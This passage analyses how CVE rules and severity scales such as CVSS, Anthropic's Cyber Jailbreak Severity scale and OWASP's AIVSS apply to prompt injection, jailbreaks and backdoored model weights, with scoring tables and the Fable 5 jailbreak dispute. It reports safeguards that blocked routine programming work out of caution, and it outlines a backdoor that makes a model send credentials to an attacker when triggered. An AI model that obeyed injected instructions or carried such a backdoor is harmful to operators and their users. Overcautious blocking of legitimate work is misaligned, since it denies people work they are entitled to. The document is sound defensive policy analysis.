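Rule 4.2.3 limits such exclusions by barring CNAs from deciding a case solely on the type of technology. The rule's examples include AI and cloud technology, so a CNA cannot refuse a case just because it involves a model or a cloud service. OpenAI can reply that it excludes certain kinds of behaviour, not AI as such, and its policy does cover security flaws in AI products. Its general exclusion of server-side problems comes closer to breaking the rule. OpenAI might argue that customers have nothing to install,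 but the CVE Program also recommends assigning a CVE number when a flaw could cause significant harm, even if customers don't need to act.

OpenAI also doesn't make the final decision on whether an already public flaw gets a CVE number, because a supervising body in the CVE Program can direct another CNA to assign one.

Rule 4.1.6 gives OpenAI more support on jailbreaks. Under this rule, a way around an "inherently imperfect" method of detecting or preventing attacks should not count as a vulnerability. Training a model to refuse harmful requests can be seen as such a method, since it reduces harmful answers without eliminating them. The rule makes exceptions for fundamentally ineffective methods and for specific flaws in a method's implementation. A researcher whose jailbreak worked every time could try to use the first exception, but would have to show that the safeguard was useless, not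 just that one prompt defeated it.

### Whether a secure way to use a model exists

Rule 4.2.14 applies when one product is vulnerable because it uses another product's functions. It has three branches:

| Is there a secure way to use the functions? | What the CNA does |
|---|---|
| Yes | Must assign a number to each known vulnerable product that uses them |
| No | Must assign a single number |
| The CNA is uncertain | Should assign a different number to each known vulnerable product |

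For prompt injection, the answer depends on how broadly one describes the function. If the function is generating text, there is a secure way to use it, as the chatbot that scored 0 shows. Developers can also keep untrusted text away from a model with powerful tools, or require a person to approve each dangerous action. On this view, the vulnerable product is the agent that combines untrusted text with a shell and credentials, and each such agent needs its own number.

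A critic could object that this is like calling a network server secure when it is unplugged, because companies buy agents to read outside text and act on it without constant supervision. If that is the function, developers have no dependable way to stop the model from obeying an injected instruction, and the second branch applies. One CVE would then cover every agent that relied on the model in this way. It would probably stay open for years and list every version as affected, so it would have the same problem as the 10.0 base score.

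The first branch fits better, because the rule depends on whether any secure way exists, not on whether it is the most useful one. Under that branch, each vulnerable application gets a separate number. A CNA that could not decide would reach the same result under the third branch.

CNAs already do this. GCVE's page lists 19 CVE records under CWE-1427, a category for prompt injection in the Common Weakness Enumeration, a public catalogue of flaw types. The category covers products that build prompts in a way that prevents the model from separating users' input from developers' directions. The records for GitLab, Amazon's tools and MoviePilot name the application or toolkit as the affected product, not the model inside it. GitLab and Amazon also fixed their flaws in their own software. Amazon's flaw let a crafted prompt bypass the step where a person approves the code, and the company could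 repair that step without making the model more resistant to injection.

This approach has gaps. The CVE Program recommends against numbering flaws in products that were never publicly available, so even dangerous flaws in an agent that a company builds only for itself will normally get no number. Nineteen is also a small number given how many applications use models, although CNAs may file similar flaws under other categories.

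The CVE Program has been slow to produce guidance on AI, but its draft guidance also points to applications. In December 2024, a member of the CVE Board (2024) warned that outside organisations might define the limits if the program did not. On 1 October 2025, the program's AI Working Group gave the CVE Board (2025) a draft playbook for organisations that release products containing AI, covering prompt injection and flaws in loading models. The group stressed that most problems arise in the applications of models, not in the models. Board members asked for clearer distinctions between vulnerabilities, weaknesses and exploits, and had not decided whether to publish the guidance as a white paper or a blog post. The rules for assigning CVE numbers that took effect in August 2026 mention AI only in rule 4.2.3.

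The group had earlier reached a more specific conclusion, which Keller reports in *No CVE, no problem?*, an article for the security company Zafran. It concluded that prompt injections that merely evade detection generally should not get a CVE number, but that those that produce a familiar security weakness, such as exposing personal data, can. This distinction resembles the one between the chatbot and the agent, and it would let a CNA decide many cases without first settling whether the model itself is defective.

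### The argument for identifying weaknesses in models

Keller argues that the lack of common identifiers for AI weaknesses delays fixes. Researchers publish findings in blogs, code repositories and separate advisories, often using different names for the same problem. Security teams then struggle to remove duplicates and compare severity, and their scanning tools have no standard list of weaknesses to check for. Palo Alto Networks' *Bridging Cybersecurity and AI* adds that attacks on models can stay hidden for long periods because most security tools are designed for software that follows fixed rules. Keller's company and Palo Alto Networks sell security products, so both benefit if customers treat model weaknesses as a new class of threat, but the problem of scattered reports is real.

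An identifier does not need a severity score. If ten companies found that the same string made a certain model leak its instructions, a shared identifier would help them confirm they had found the same flaw, even if the harm ranged from none to a serious breach. Similarly, the CVE Program tells CNAs to assign an identifier when they can't reach a clear decision, so that people can discuss the "Vulnerability-like" issue under one name.

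The identifier could also come from a system other than CVE. Cattell and Ghosh propose one called Coordinated Flaw Disclosure, with a process for judging whether a reported flaw is valid. They suggest using model cards, in which developers describe a model's purpose and limits, to establish what the model is supposed to do. A reviewer could then compare a reported failure with the developer's claims. The proposal also covers problems, such as bias, that CVE was never meant to track. Its weakness is that a developer could exclude many reports by writing a narrow model card, much as a software supplier can with its security policy.

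A separate system of this kind seems more suitable than CVE for general susceptibility to prompt injection, because it could accept statistical evidence and would not need a fixed version or a patch. The case for a CVE number is stronger when someone has altered a particular model.

### Backdoored weights

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when a model receives a certain trigger. An attacker can create one by adding malicious examples to the training data. NVIDIA gives the example of an image classifier that mislabels any picture containing the trigger. It considers such deliberate poisoning the one case in which a CVE number for a model may be worthwhile, but thinks that even then, checking where data and models come from will often work better.

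Suppose an attacker alters a popular coding model and uploads the altered copy to a public hub. The copy works normally until it reads a certain phrase, and then it issues a command that sends credentials to the attacker. The differences from ordinary prompt injection are substantial:

| | General susceptibility to prompt injection | Backdoor in one set of weights |
|---|---|---|
| What is affected | Nearly every capable model | An identifiable file and copies derived from it |
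| How to confirm it | Measure a success rate over many attempts | Enter the trigger and compare the result with a clean copy |
| What users can do | Limit the application's tools and data | Replace the file |
| What a CVE record adds | Little beyond a general warning | Tells users which file to remove |

Scoring the backdoor still requires assuming a deployment. The backdoor could score as high as 10.0 in an agent that reads strangers' text and runs the model's commands automatically, but it would score 0 in a chatbot without tools or secrets, where the command would be harmless text. But a worst-case score is useful here because it applies only to the backdoored file, not the clean version, so only companies that find that file on their systems have a reason to act.

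Attack complexity is also easier to score. A backdoor that responds reliably to its trigger fits Low, even if the trigger is secret at first, because the person who planted the backdoor knows the phrase.

The CVE rules allow a CVE number in this case but don't require one. Under rule 4.1.8, a CNA may treat a product as vulnerable if someone has modified it to become malicious, and the rule's examples include backdoors and similar supply chain attacks. A tampered copy of a trusted model fits this rule. A model that an attacker trained to be malicious from the start and released under a new name is closer to the general-purpose malicious code that rule 4.1.7 excludes.

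Other developers may have fine-tuned the altered model before anyone discovered the backdoor. If their versions inherited it, the whole family would probably get a single CVE number under rule 4.2.13, provided a CNA accepts inherited weights as shared code. But fine-tuning might have weakened or removed the backdoor, so someone would have to test each version with the trigger. Until then, the CVE record can list those versions as "unknown" instead of "affected".

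## Severity scales built for models and agents

CVSS measures the harm an attack does to computer systems, which is why the same prompt injection can score 0 in a chatbot and 10.0 in an agent. A jailbreak may not harm the systems of the company running the model. For example, someone could persuade a company's chatbot to help write malicious software, then use that software against a hospital.

AI companies and security groups have therefore built other scales. Anthropic's scale for jailbreaks leaves out the application around the model, and the model's developer supplies the score. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, has a scale for AI agents that includes facts about the agent, so the score has to come from someone who knows those facts.

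### The Fable 5 dispute

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They share one underlying model, but Fable 5 has stronger safeguards, including smaller AI systems, called classifiers, that block dangerous requests and answers. Anthropic offered Fable 5 to the public and gave Mythos 5 only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme.

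Three days later, the US government placed export controls on both models, which barred foreign nationals from using them. It had learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. It restored Mythos 5 to some US organisations after the government approved this on 26 June. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

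Two accounts of the Fable 5 jailbreak differ on its severity. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the think tank Center for a New American Security, describes researchers who could apparently extract information useful for cyberattacks. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) instead describes routine defensive work that the safeguards had blocked out of caution. Anthropic found that many less capable models could identify the same software vulnerabilities. In one case Fable 5 wrote code to demonstrate an attack, and every other model Anthropic tested could do the same.

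Both accounts can be true, because information can help an attacker and also be available elsewhere. Developers and governments had not agreed on which of these facts should determine severity.

Treating every jailbreak as an emergency can lead to safeguards that interfere with legitimate work. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* reports that Apostol Vassilev of NIST proved that no finite set of safeguards can withstand every adversarial prompt. Developers therefore need some way to decide which jailbreaks to fix first.

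### The four axes of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

In early July 2026, Anthropic published a draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The scale covers only jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. An analyst scores each jailbreak on four axes:

| Axis | What it measures | What scores high | What scores low |
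|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools and information | Expert-level output, or major help to experts, with severe consequences if misused | Output that existing tools already provide |
| Breadth | How many targets, tasks or types of attack the technique works on | Many different offensive tasks | A single vulnerability |
| Ease of weaponization | How much effort and skill it takes to turn a known technique into a working attack | Success on the first or second try | Skilled prompting and many retries |
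| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | A technique that is already public | Months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter who keeps it confidential |

None of these axes covers the application's permissions or data. Capability gain compares what the attacker can do with the jailbreak to what the same attacker could do using the alternatives.

Two of the axes involve different kinds of expertise. Capability gain depends on whether the output would help someone who already knows how to attack computers, while ease of weaponization depends on how well the attacker must know language models. A jailbreak that takes great skill to reproduce but gives valuable help to an experienced hacker would score high on capability gain and low on ease of weaponization.

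The CJS scale also accounts for unreliable attacks better than CVSS, which has no metric for an attack's success rate. A jailbreak that usually fails scores lower on ease of weaponization. If it works but produces many wrong answers, it scores lower on capability gain, because the attacker needs expert judgment to tell which answers are useful.

The draft is less clear about automated attempts. Anthropic defines ease of weaponization by human effort but lists needing many retries as a reason for a low score. An attacker can write a program that retries a prompt hundreds of times with almost no human effort, so even a technique that rarely works may soon succeed. Analysts would rate such a jailbreak hard to use if they counted retries, but might rate it easy if they counted hours of work. The developer's monitoring may also detect the attacker before any attempt succeeds.

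### From four scores to one level

The analyst adds the four scores, and the total places the jailbreak at one of five levels: CJS-0 (None or Informational), CJS-1 (Low), CJS-2 (Medium), CJS-3 (High) or CJS-4 (Critical). If capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, however broad, easy or well known it is.

Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. This gives a possible reason for adding the scores. Suppose that each extra point on any axis multiplies the danger by the same number, *k*. With G, B, W and D standing for the four scores in the order of the table, the total danger is proportional to:

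```
k^G × k^B × k^W × k^D = k^(G + B + W + D)
```

If the scale were logarithmic, adding points would amount to multiplying the four components of the danger. A technique that works on twice as many targets, for example, could do about twice as much damage. But Anthropic calls the scale logarithmic only "in spirit", and a point of breadth may not be worth the same as a point of capability gain.

Addition can also give very different jailbreaks the same level. One might give expert-level help with a single vulnerability, require great skill to use and be known only to a trusted researcher. Another might score 1 on every axis:

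| Jailbreak | Gain | Breadth | Ease | Discoverability | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert help with one vulnerability, known to one researcher | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Modest help with a few tasks, somewhat easy to find and use | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |

Both start at the same level, although a developer might want to respond to them differently. Anthropic allows for this by treating the calculated level as a minimum. Analysts can raise it but never lower it. Anthropic gives three examples of reasons to do so:

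- The jailbreak produced something dangerous in its own right, such as a new critical vulnerability in widely used software.
- The developer has no way to fix the problem soon.
- The jailbreak becomes much more dangerous in combination with other unfixed findings.

The first reason makes the score depend partly on how many people use the software in which the model found the vulnerability. The score still does not depend on the application that runs the model.

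Raising a level on the CJS scale also has a different purpose from rescoring a library flaw under CVSS. A product maker can lower the flaw's CVSS score because it knows facts that the library's maintainer had to assume. A company whose chatbot has no tools can't lower the CJS level, because tools were never among the assumptions.

*Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes Anthropic's examples for the two ends of the scale. A public prompt that disables a model's safety behaviour across many offensive tasks is CJS-4. A jailbreak that produces an SQL injection example found in common tutorials is CJS-0. The second jailbreak gets past a safeguard but gives the attacker nothing that a web search wouldn't.

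### A reference point that moves

Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a vulnerability that became public in December 2021. In two hypothetical examples, someone jailbreaks a model to find the flaw that month, when no other tool or model could, so the capability gain is large. In a third, someone jailbreaks a present-day model to do the same thing. The gain is zero because the flaw is now well known and every scanner detects it, so the jailbreak is rated CJS-0.

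A CJS level can change without any change to the model, because the scale combines the attacker's current alternatives and the technique's publicity with its other factors in a single number. The level falls when other tools become as capable and rises when someone publishes the technique. A CVSS base score does not fall in this way, because CVSS keeps attackers' behaviour in the separate threat metrics.

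The Fable 5 jailbreak that led to the export controls would score low on the same measure. If other available models could find the same vulnerabilities and write the same demonstration, the capability gain would be at or near zero, and a gain of zero would make the jailbreak CJS-0.

Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but that conclusion depends on what the researchers asked the model to do. Anthropic's comparison covers the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. Even if weaker models can reproduce those results, the technique might still draw out stronger abilities on a harder target. To confirm Anthropic's claim, a tester would need to try the jailbreak on tasks that weaker models cannot do.

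Similar results can also hide a difference in the effort and resources required. According to Mitchell, a technique still counts as severe if it greatly reduces the expertise, time or resources an attacker needs. If Fable 5 found a flaw in a minute and a weaker model found the same flaw after a week of expert supervision, Fable 5 would still provide some capability gain.

AI companies have discussed a broader problem with moving reference points in connection with their safety policies. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, distinguishes static assessments from dynamic ones, which consider how much risk a model adds to what already exists. Its *Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) finds drawbacks in both. Static assessments are consistent, but they can hold back a careful developer while others proceed with weaker safeguards. Dynamic assessments respond to changing circumstances,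 but they may allow a gradual increase in danger that the Forum calls "risk creep".

The CJS scale is dynamic, and two developers could cause this kind of creep without either breaking the rules. Suppose both developers' models can find a class of vulnerability that no other tool can, and researchers jailbreak both. Each developer could say that its own jailbreak adds little because attackers can use the other's model. Both jailbreaks would get low levels, even though attackers would have a new ability until both were fixed.

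An assessor could prevent this by excluding other jailbroken models from the comparison, at least while their developers can still repair them. Anthropic's draft compares a jailbreak with "publicly deployed resources" but does not mention this exclusion. The exclusion would not help with a model that anyone can download, because the developer cannot withdraw copies people already have.

Each published level therefore needs a date and a list of the tools in the comparison. Without them, a government that reads "CJS-1" can't tell whether the jailbreak gives little help or whether many other tools give the same dangerous help. A CVSS vector similarly omits the deployment the analyst assumed.

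### Who decides the level

Researchers who find a jailbreak in Fable 5 can send it to Anthropic through HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws. Anthropic then judges how badly its own safeguards failed, and it has a commercial reason to prefer a low severity level.

The rule against lowering a calculated level does little to limit the company's influence over the result, because the company also chooses the axis scores. It has the most influence through capability gain, because a score of zero on that axis cancels the other three. Scoring this axis also requires a comparison with other tools, which is easier for a developer with access to many models than for an independent researcher.

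In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Gleave writes that AI developers listen to reports but dispute their severity, decide alone when to update safeguards and do not guarantee that they will act. Gleave leads FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for many developers before release, so researchers with fewer contacts probably have less influence. A published scale would at least let a researcher identify the disputed point. A developer can more easily answer "You scored breadth as 1, but the technique works on five kinds of attack" than a complaint that it is not taking a report seriously.

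Software vendors score their own flaws too, but a separate organisation, FIRST, maintains the CVSS scale they use, and outsiders can publish a different vector, as NVD did for LangChain. A jailbreak's level is harder to check because the developer has good reason to keep the technique secret, and an outsider who sees only the level and a short description can't repeat the test.

A technique that a trusted reporter keeps confidential scores 0 for discoverability, while a public one gets the full score. A researcher who publishes a jailbreak because the developer ignored it therefore raises its severity level. The increase is reasonable because more attackers can use the technique, but it also gives frustrated researchers a way to force a faster response. A score of 0 may be too low even when the reporter stays silent, because someone else may have found the same technique.

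Government testers could provide an independent check by scoring capability gain themselves. The developer would then no longer control the axis that can reduce any finding to CJS-0. Researchers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested Fable 5's old and new safeguards, and Anthropic has promised to notify government counterparts of significant jailbreaks.

### The Frontier Model Forum's framework

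In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum proposed an industry scale for jailbreaks. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, describes it as a CVSS-style system that grades them by capability gain, scope and how easy they are to deploy. These criteria closely resemble the first three axes of the CJS scale, although the Forum's scale may have others. "Deploy" here means that an attacker uses a jailbreak, not that a company uses a model, so none of the three criteria depends on what the surrounding application can reach.

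The Forum's involvement changes who is responsible for the scale and, less clearly, what it measures. A common scale would spare governments from translating between companies' terms. But the Forum's members are AI developers, so the industry would still set the standard by which others judge its safeguards.

A jailbreak scale also fits the way those members already manage risk. According to Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), every member has published a safety framework that names advanced cyber threats as a key risk. These frameworks set capability thresholds. When a model reaches one and could enable serious harm, the developer adds safeguards. A jailbreak scale rates how serious a failure of those safeguards is.

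To limit risk creep, a developer could report both whether a jailbreak exposes an ability above a fixed threshold and how much it adds to what current tools can do. A jailbreak that exposed a dangerous ability would then stay visible in the record even after other models acquired that ability. The Forum considers the choice between fixed and moving reference points an open question and acknowledges that thresholds for cyber risks are difficult to set.

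### What a jailbroken model can reach

Resilient Cyber objects that scales like Anthropic's leave out the systems a model can access, the actions it can take on its own and the data it can read. It argues that jailbreaking a customer service chatbot is entirely different from jailbreaking a model with autonomous access to a company's production systems, even if the technique is the same.

This is true for the companies that run the two applications. But Anthropic designed the CJS scale for developers deciding how urgently to fix a safeguard, and for governments deciding whether to intervene. For them, the main danger is an attacker who gets help from the model and uses it elsewhere. That attacker will choose whichever application is easiest to jailbreak and doesn't need the operator's data.

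The chatbot that answers questions about opening hours shows how far the two approaches can diverge. Suppose it runs on a highly capable model and a visitor uses a jailbreak to get expert help with cyberattacks:

| | Chatbot without tools | Agent with a shell and credentials |
|---|---|---|
| Danger to the company that runs it | None to its systems or data | Loss of files, cloud account and customer database |
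| Danger to everyone else from the model's help | The same expert help | The same expert help |
| CVSS 4.0 score for prompt injection | 0 | 10.0 |
| CJS level for the jailbreak | Same as for the agent | Same as for the chatbot |

Leaving the deployment out of the CJS level is sensible for the scale's intended purpose. If Anthropic included the model's access to company systems, a jailbreak would get a lower level in the chatbot even though it was just as useful to attackers there as anywhere else.

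Tools can still affect a CJS level, but only by helping the attacker, not by exposing the operator's data. Anthropic gives a higher score for ease of weaponization when the model does more of the work, and a model that can run and correct its own code may leave the attacker less to do than one that only writes text.

Resilient Cyber's objection does apply if companies use CJS levels to decide which of their own applications to repair. A company might ignore a CJS-1 jailbreak that lets strangers direct an agent with access to its production systems, because the technique gives attackers no new expertise. It needs a score that includes the agent's permissions. Resilient Cyber expects most organisations not to produce one, since most never adapted CVSS base scores to their own circumstances either.

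### OWASP's scale for agents

OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) factors what an agent can do into its severity scores. It covers security problems in AI systems generally, such as poisoned training data, but its initial focus is OWASP's list of core risks for agents. OWASP released version 0.8 in March 2026.

AIVSS combines a CVSS base score with ten factors that describe the agent, such as how independently it acts and which tools it controls. An analyst scores each factor 0, 0.5 or 1, so together they can contribute up to 10 points. AIVSS also includes a threat multiplier to account for attackers' activity and a mitigation factor to account for the system's defences.

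The opening-hours chatbot would score 0 for tools, and the support agent with a shell would score 1. The model's developer cannot supply these values, because the same model may be used in both applications. A company selling a finished agent could supply most of them, but its customers may decide which accounts the agent can use and which actions a person must approve.

The AIVSS project acknowledges a mathematical problem with its factors. Adding their values treats every step on the scale as equal, but the values are ordinal, meaning that they rank cases without measuring the distance between them. An agent that scores 1 for autonomy acts more independently than one that scores 0.5, but not necessarily twice as independently.

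Changing the middle value shows why this matters. Suppose one agent has four factors at the highest value and six at zero, while another has nine at the middle value and one at zero:

| Agent | Total if the middle value is 0.5 | Total if the middle value is 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Four factors at the highest value | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Nine factors at the middle value | 4.5 | 2.7 |

Both choices keep the three values in the same order, but switching from one to the other reverses the order of the agents. The second agent's higher total under AIVSS's values therefore depends on the choice of 0.5 as well as on facts about the agents. Small differences between totals are weak evidence that one agent is more dangerous than another.

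The CJS scale also adds ordinal scores, so it has the same problem. CVSS 3.1 does arithmetic on judgments too, but FIRST's working group fitted its constants to experts' severity bands. AIVSS could test its values similarly by asking experts to rank realistic agents and comparing their ranking with the calculated one.

The people behind AIVSS are a more varied group than the developers who drafted the CJS scale. According to Resilient Cyber, whose author is a founding member, the others include people from NIST, the National Security Agency, CISA, MITRE and the bank JP Morgan. Anthropic, Google and Microsoft are also represented, so AI developers have a say alongside government bodies and customers. Resilient Cyber argues that jailbreak scoring should also move to an organisation of this kind, and considers AIVSS the most natural choice.

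### Counting the same danger twice

Combining a CVSS base score with agent factors can count the same fact twice. Suppose a flaw lets an attacker control an agent that works unattended and runs commands with high privileges. A CVSS analyst has already used the high privileges to justify High values for impact, and the lack of supervision to justify None for User Interaction. An AIVSS analyst might then count these facts again by giving the agent 1 for tools and 1 for autonomy.

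How much this changes the result depends on the formula. Two simplified formulas, which are illustrations and omit AIVSS's threat and mitigation adjustments, show the range. B is the base score and F is the total of the agent factors:

```
Average:            (B + F) / 2
Closing the gap:    B + (10 − B) × F / 10
```

The first formula gives the two parts equal weight. The second uses the agent factors to raise the base score part of the way to 10.

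Take a flaw that scores 7.3 under CVSS 3.1 in a program with few privileges and 9.8 in one with high privileges. Suppose that the agent's other features contribute 4 points to F, and that its ability to run powerful commands can contribute one more:

| Where the analyst counts the powerful commands | Average | Closing the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 5.65 | 8.38 |
| In the agent factors only | 6.15 | 8.65 |
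| In the base score only | 6.90 | 9.88 |
| In both | 7.40 | 9.90 |

The average adds half a point for a fact that the base score already includes. The other formula adds only 0.02, because the base score is so close to 10, but for the same reason the agent factors have almost no effect. An agent with a total of 1 would score 9.82 and one with a total of 9 would score 9.98, although the second might be far more dangerous.

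Some overlap is legitimate. Privileges determine how much damage an attack can do, while autonomy also affects whether a person has time to notice and stop it. CVSS has no metric for how quickly an operator could interrupt an agent, so an autonomy factor can add information. It double-counts the danger only to the extent that the analyst has already used the same fact in the base score.

A larger problem is that, under the reasonable worst-case rule, a library's base score describes an imagined program, while the agent factors describe a real one. Combining them can produce a score that fits neither. If an analyst gives a model a worst-case base score of 10.0 and then scores the opening-hours chatbot, which has a factor total of 1, averaging gives 5.5 and the other formula gives 10.0. Scoring the chatbot directly under CVSS gives 0 for prompt injection. The agent factors can't correct a base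 score that assumes a shell the chatbot doesn't have.

An analyst can avoid most of this by replacing the base score's assumptions with facts about the actual application before adding any agent factors. Those factors should then cover only what the CVSS vector leaves out, and the analyst should record in writing where each fact was used. If a CVSS score already reflects the availability of an exploit or a company's own protections, applying AIVSS's threat multiplier or mitigation factor for the same reason would also count those facts twice.

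## Rescoring the same flaw for different deployments

Rescoring replaces the assumptions behind a base score with facts about one product or deployment. Suppliers rescore flaws in the libraries their products contain, and operators rescore flaws in the software they run. Under CVSS 3.1, the LangChain flaw that lets attackers steal an application's secrets has a base score of 9.3. Depending on the deployment, its score can be as low as 0 or as high as 10.0.

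### Suppliers and operators

A supplier publishes a new base score for its product, setting the base metrics themselves to match how the product uses the library. A product that uses the library only on local files therefore has `AV:L`, where the library's own vector has `AV:N`.

An operator keeps the base metrics and adds environmental ones. Most of these are modified base metrics, which have the same possible values as the originals and an M in front of their names. For example, `MAV:L` sets Attack Vector to Local for one deployment. If the operator leaves out any modified metric, the base value applies.

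The operator can also rate how much a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability would matter. The examples below use only the Confidentiality Requirement (CR). FIRST reserves a CR of High for systems where a loss of confidentiality would probably be catastrophic for the organisation or for people associated with it, such as customers.

A supplier and an operator who start from the same facts will normally get the same score, but the operator's vector is easier to check because it contains both the original value, `AV:N`, and the modified one, `MAV:L`. The supplier's new vector contains only `AV:L`, so a customer has to look up the library's vector to see what changed.

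Suppliers sometimes keep a library's vector when they score a flaw for their own products. Red Hat rates the LangChain flaw Critical for its products, using the same vector that GitHub chose for the library. It doesn't describe how its products use LangChain, so customers can't tell whether Red Hat found that the worst case applies to those products or just kept the library's values.

### The LangChain flaw in four deployments

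The examples start from GitHub's base vector. Its four exploitability metrics have their most severe values, Scope is Changed, and impact is High for confidentiality, Low for integrity and None for availability.

| Deployment | Metrics added | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A public chatbot that takes text from strangers and has access keys in its environment | None | 9.3 (Critical) |
| An analyst's notebook (a document containing runnable code) that reads only local files and has little worth stealing | `MAV:L/MS:U/MC:L/MI:L` | 5.1 (Medium) |
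| A public service whose environment holds the credentials for a bank's customer records | `CR:H` | 10.0 (Critical) |
| A program that includes langchain-core but never uses the affected features | `MC:N/MI:N` | 0 (None) |

The environmental formula differs from the base formula mainly in how it calculates impact. It multiplies each kind of harm by the matching security requirement and caps the combined result, the modified impact sub-score (MISS), at 0.915:

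```
MISS = minimum of 0.915 and
       1 − (1 − CR × MC) × (1 − IR × MI) × (1 − AR × MA)

If Modified Scope is Unchanged:
    Impact = 6.42 × MISS
If Modified Scope is Changed:
    Impact = 7.52 × (MISS − 0.029) − 3.25 × (MISS × 0.9731 − 0.02)^13
```

CR counts as 0.5 if it is Low, 1 if it is Medium or empty, and 1.5 if it is High. IR and AR, the requirements for integrity and availability, are empty in all four examples and so count as 1. The remaining steps match the base formula:

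| Step | Chatbot | Notebook | Bank service | Unused features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploitability | 3.887 | 2.515 | 3.887 | 3.887 |
| MISS | 0.6568 | 0.3916 | 0.8752 | 0 |
| Impact | 4.715 | 2.514 | 6.068 | −0.218 |
| Impact + Exploitability | 8.602 | 5.029 | 9.955 | Not needed |
| Multiplied by 1.08 | 9.290 | Does not apply | 10.751 | Not needed |
| Score | 9.3 | 5.1 | 10.0 | 0 |

The notebook's Attack Vector is Local because the notebook opens only files on the analyst's machine. Scope is Unchanged because an attacker could not use the notebook to reach anything controlled by another authority. Confidentiality is Low because the notebook's only key belongs to a trial account with a small spending limit. `MI:L` repeats the base value, so it does not affect the score.

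The vector leaves User Interaction at None, which fits a notebook that runs on a schedule. If a person has to start the notebook each time, the analyst can add `MUI:R`, which lowers the score to 4.4.

In the fourth deployment, exploitability stays at 3.887 even though no attack is possible, because CVSS has no metric value for a nonexistent attack path. The operator instead records that an attack would cause no harm, which brings the score to 0.

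### Why a worst-case score can still rise

Rescoring raises the bank's score, even though the base score already assumes a reasonable worst case. The base score reflects an attacker who steals important secrets, but not how badly a particular organisation would suffer from losing them, because version 3.1 treats an unset Confidentiality Requirement as Medium. With the requirement set to High, the formula gives 10.751, which CVSS caps at 10.0.

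A rise from 9.3 to 10.0 may change little, since both scores are Critical. But under NVD's vector for the flaw, which sets Scope to Unchanged, the same adjustment raises the score from 8.2 to 9.6 and moves the flaw from High to Critical.

`CR:H` does not raise every score. If a flaw is already rated High for all three kinds of harm, MISS is 0.9148 before any adjustment and can rise only to the cap of 0.915. A library flaw that gives an attacker full control therefore stays at 9.8, no matter how valuable the data is.

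In CVSS 4.0, the security requirements can't raise a score, because FIRST made the highest requirement the default. The bank would keep its score unchanged and lower the scores of its less important systems. In both versions, an operator can still raise a score by changing a modified base metric. For example, if an application downloads shared prompts and fills in the templates they contain, its operator might set Integrity and Availability to High, because a malicious template could run code.

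### The facts a rescorer needs

To rescore the LangChain flaw, an analyst needs six kinds of information, and seldom has all of it.

| Fact | Question to answer | Who usually knows | What it affects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call path | Does the application use an affected feature, directly or through another library? | The application's developers | Whether the score is 0 |
| Source of input | Can outsiders influence the data, including through web pages and documents that the model reads? | Developers and the operator | Attack Vector, Privileges Required, User Interaction |
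| Privileges | What can the application read and change? | The operator | Impact |
| Secrets | Which keys are in the environment, and what do they open? | The operator | Confidentiality and its requirement |
| Tools | Which other systems accept requests from the application? | Developers and the operator | Scope and impact |
| Human approval | Must a person act before LangChain loads the data? | The operator | User Interaction |

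To establish the call path, a developer has to search the application's code for `loads()` and for affected features that work without an explicit call to it, such as conversation history. The developer also has to search for other libraries that use those features.

Human approval justifies `MUI:R` only if the attack cannot succeed without that approval. Many agents ask a person to confirm an action such as sending an email, but that would not necessarily stop this attack, because a forged object can send a secret to the attacker while LangChain is loading the object, before the agent proposes any action.

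A supplier that sells the application knows the call path, but its customers know the secrets, so neither can produce the final score alone. The supplier can help by stating which facts matter, for example that the flaw affects only customers who have turned on conversation history.

### How often applications reach the faulty code

Vulnerability scanners usually check only whether an application includes an affected version of a library. Several recent studies have compared the scanners' alerts with the code that applications can reach.

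*CAPE* (Podder, Koscinski and Ray, 2026) built 30 open-source applications, most of them AI tools, and searched for a chain of function calls from each application's starting points to the faulty code. *From Noise to Signal* (Pu, Ying and Gu, 2026) traced 27 vulnerabilities across more than 34 million package versions in npm, the public repository for JavaScript packages. *A Reality Check on SBOM-based Vulnerability Management* (Zhou, Dacier and Konstantinou, 2025) checked the alerts for 16 small projects by hand and ran an automated test on 12 projects written in Go.

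| Study | What the researchers checked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Podder and colleagues | 6,138 alerts in 30 applications | 43.3% unreachable |
| Pu and colleagues | Packages that depend on faulty code, directly or indirectly | 68.28% unable to reach it |
| Zhou and colleagues, by hand | 113 alerts in 16 projects | 9 confirmed |
| Zhou and colleagues, automated | 121 alerts in 12 Go projects | 31 reachable |

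The results differ partly because the researchers counted different things. Pu and colleagues included packages several steps removed from the fault and found that a flaw's effects fade within a few steps. Even among packages that directly depended on a faulty one, an average of nearly 23% across six major vulnerabilities never imported any of its code.

Podder and colleagues found that about 53% of alerts in JavaScript and TypeScript projects were unreachable, compared with 27.4% in Python projects. JavaScript projects often install tools that developers need only while building the software, and scanners report flaws in those tools too. LangChain, PyTorch and vLLM are mainly Python software, so a scorer who assumes that an application reaches the faulty code will be wrong less often for them than the JavaScript and TypeScript figure suggests.

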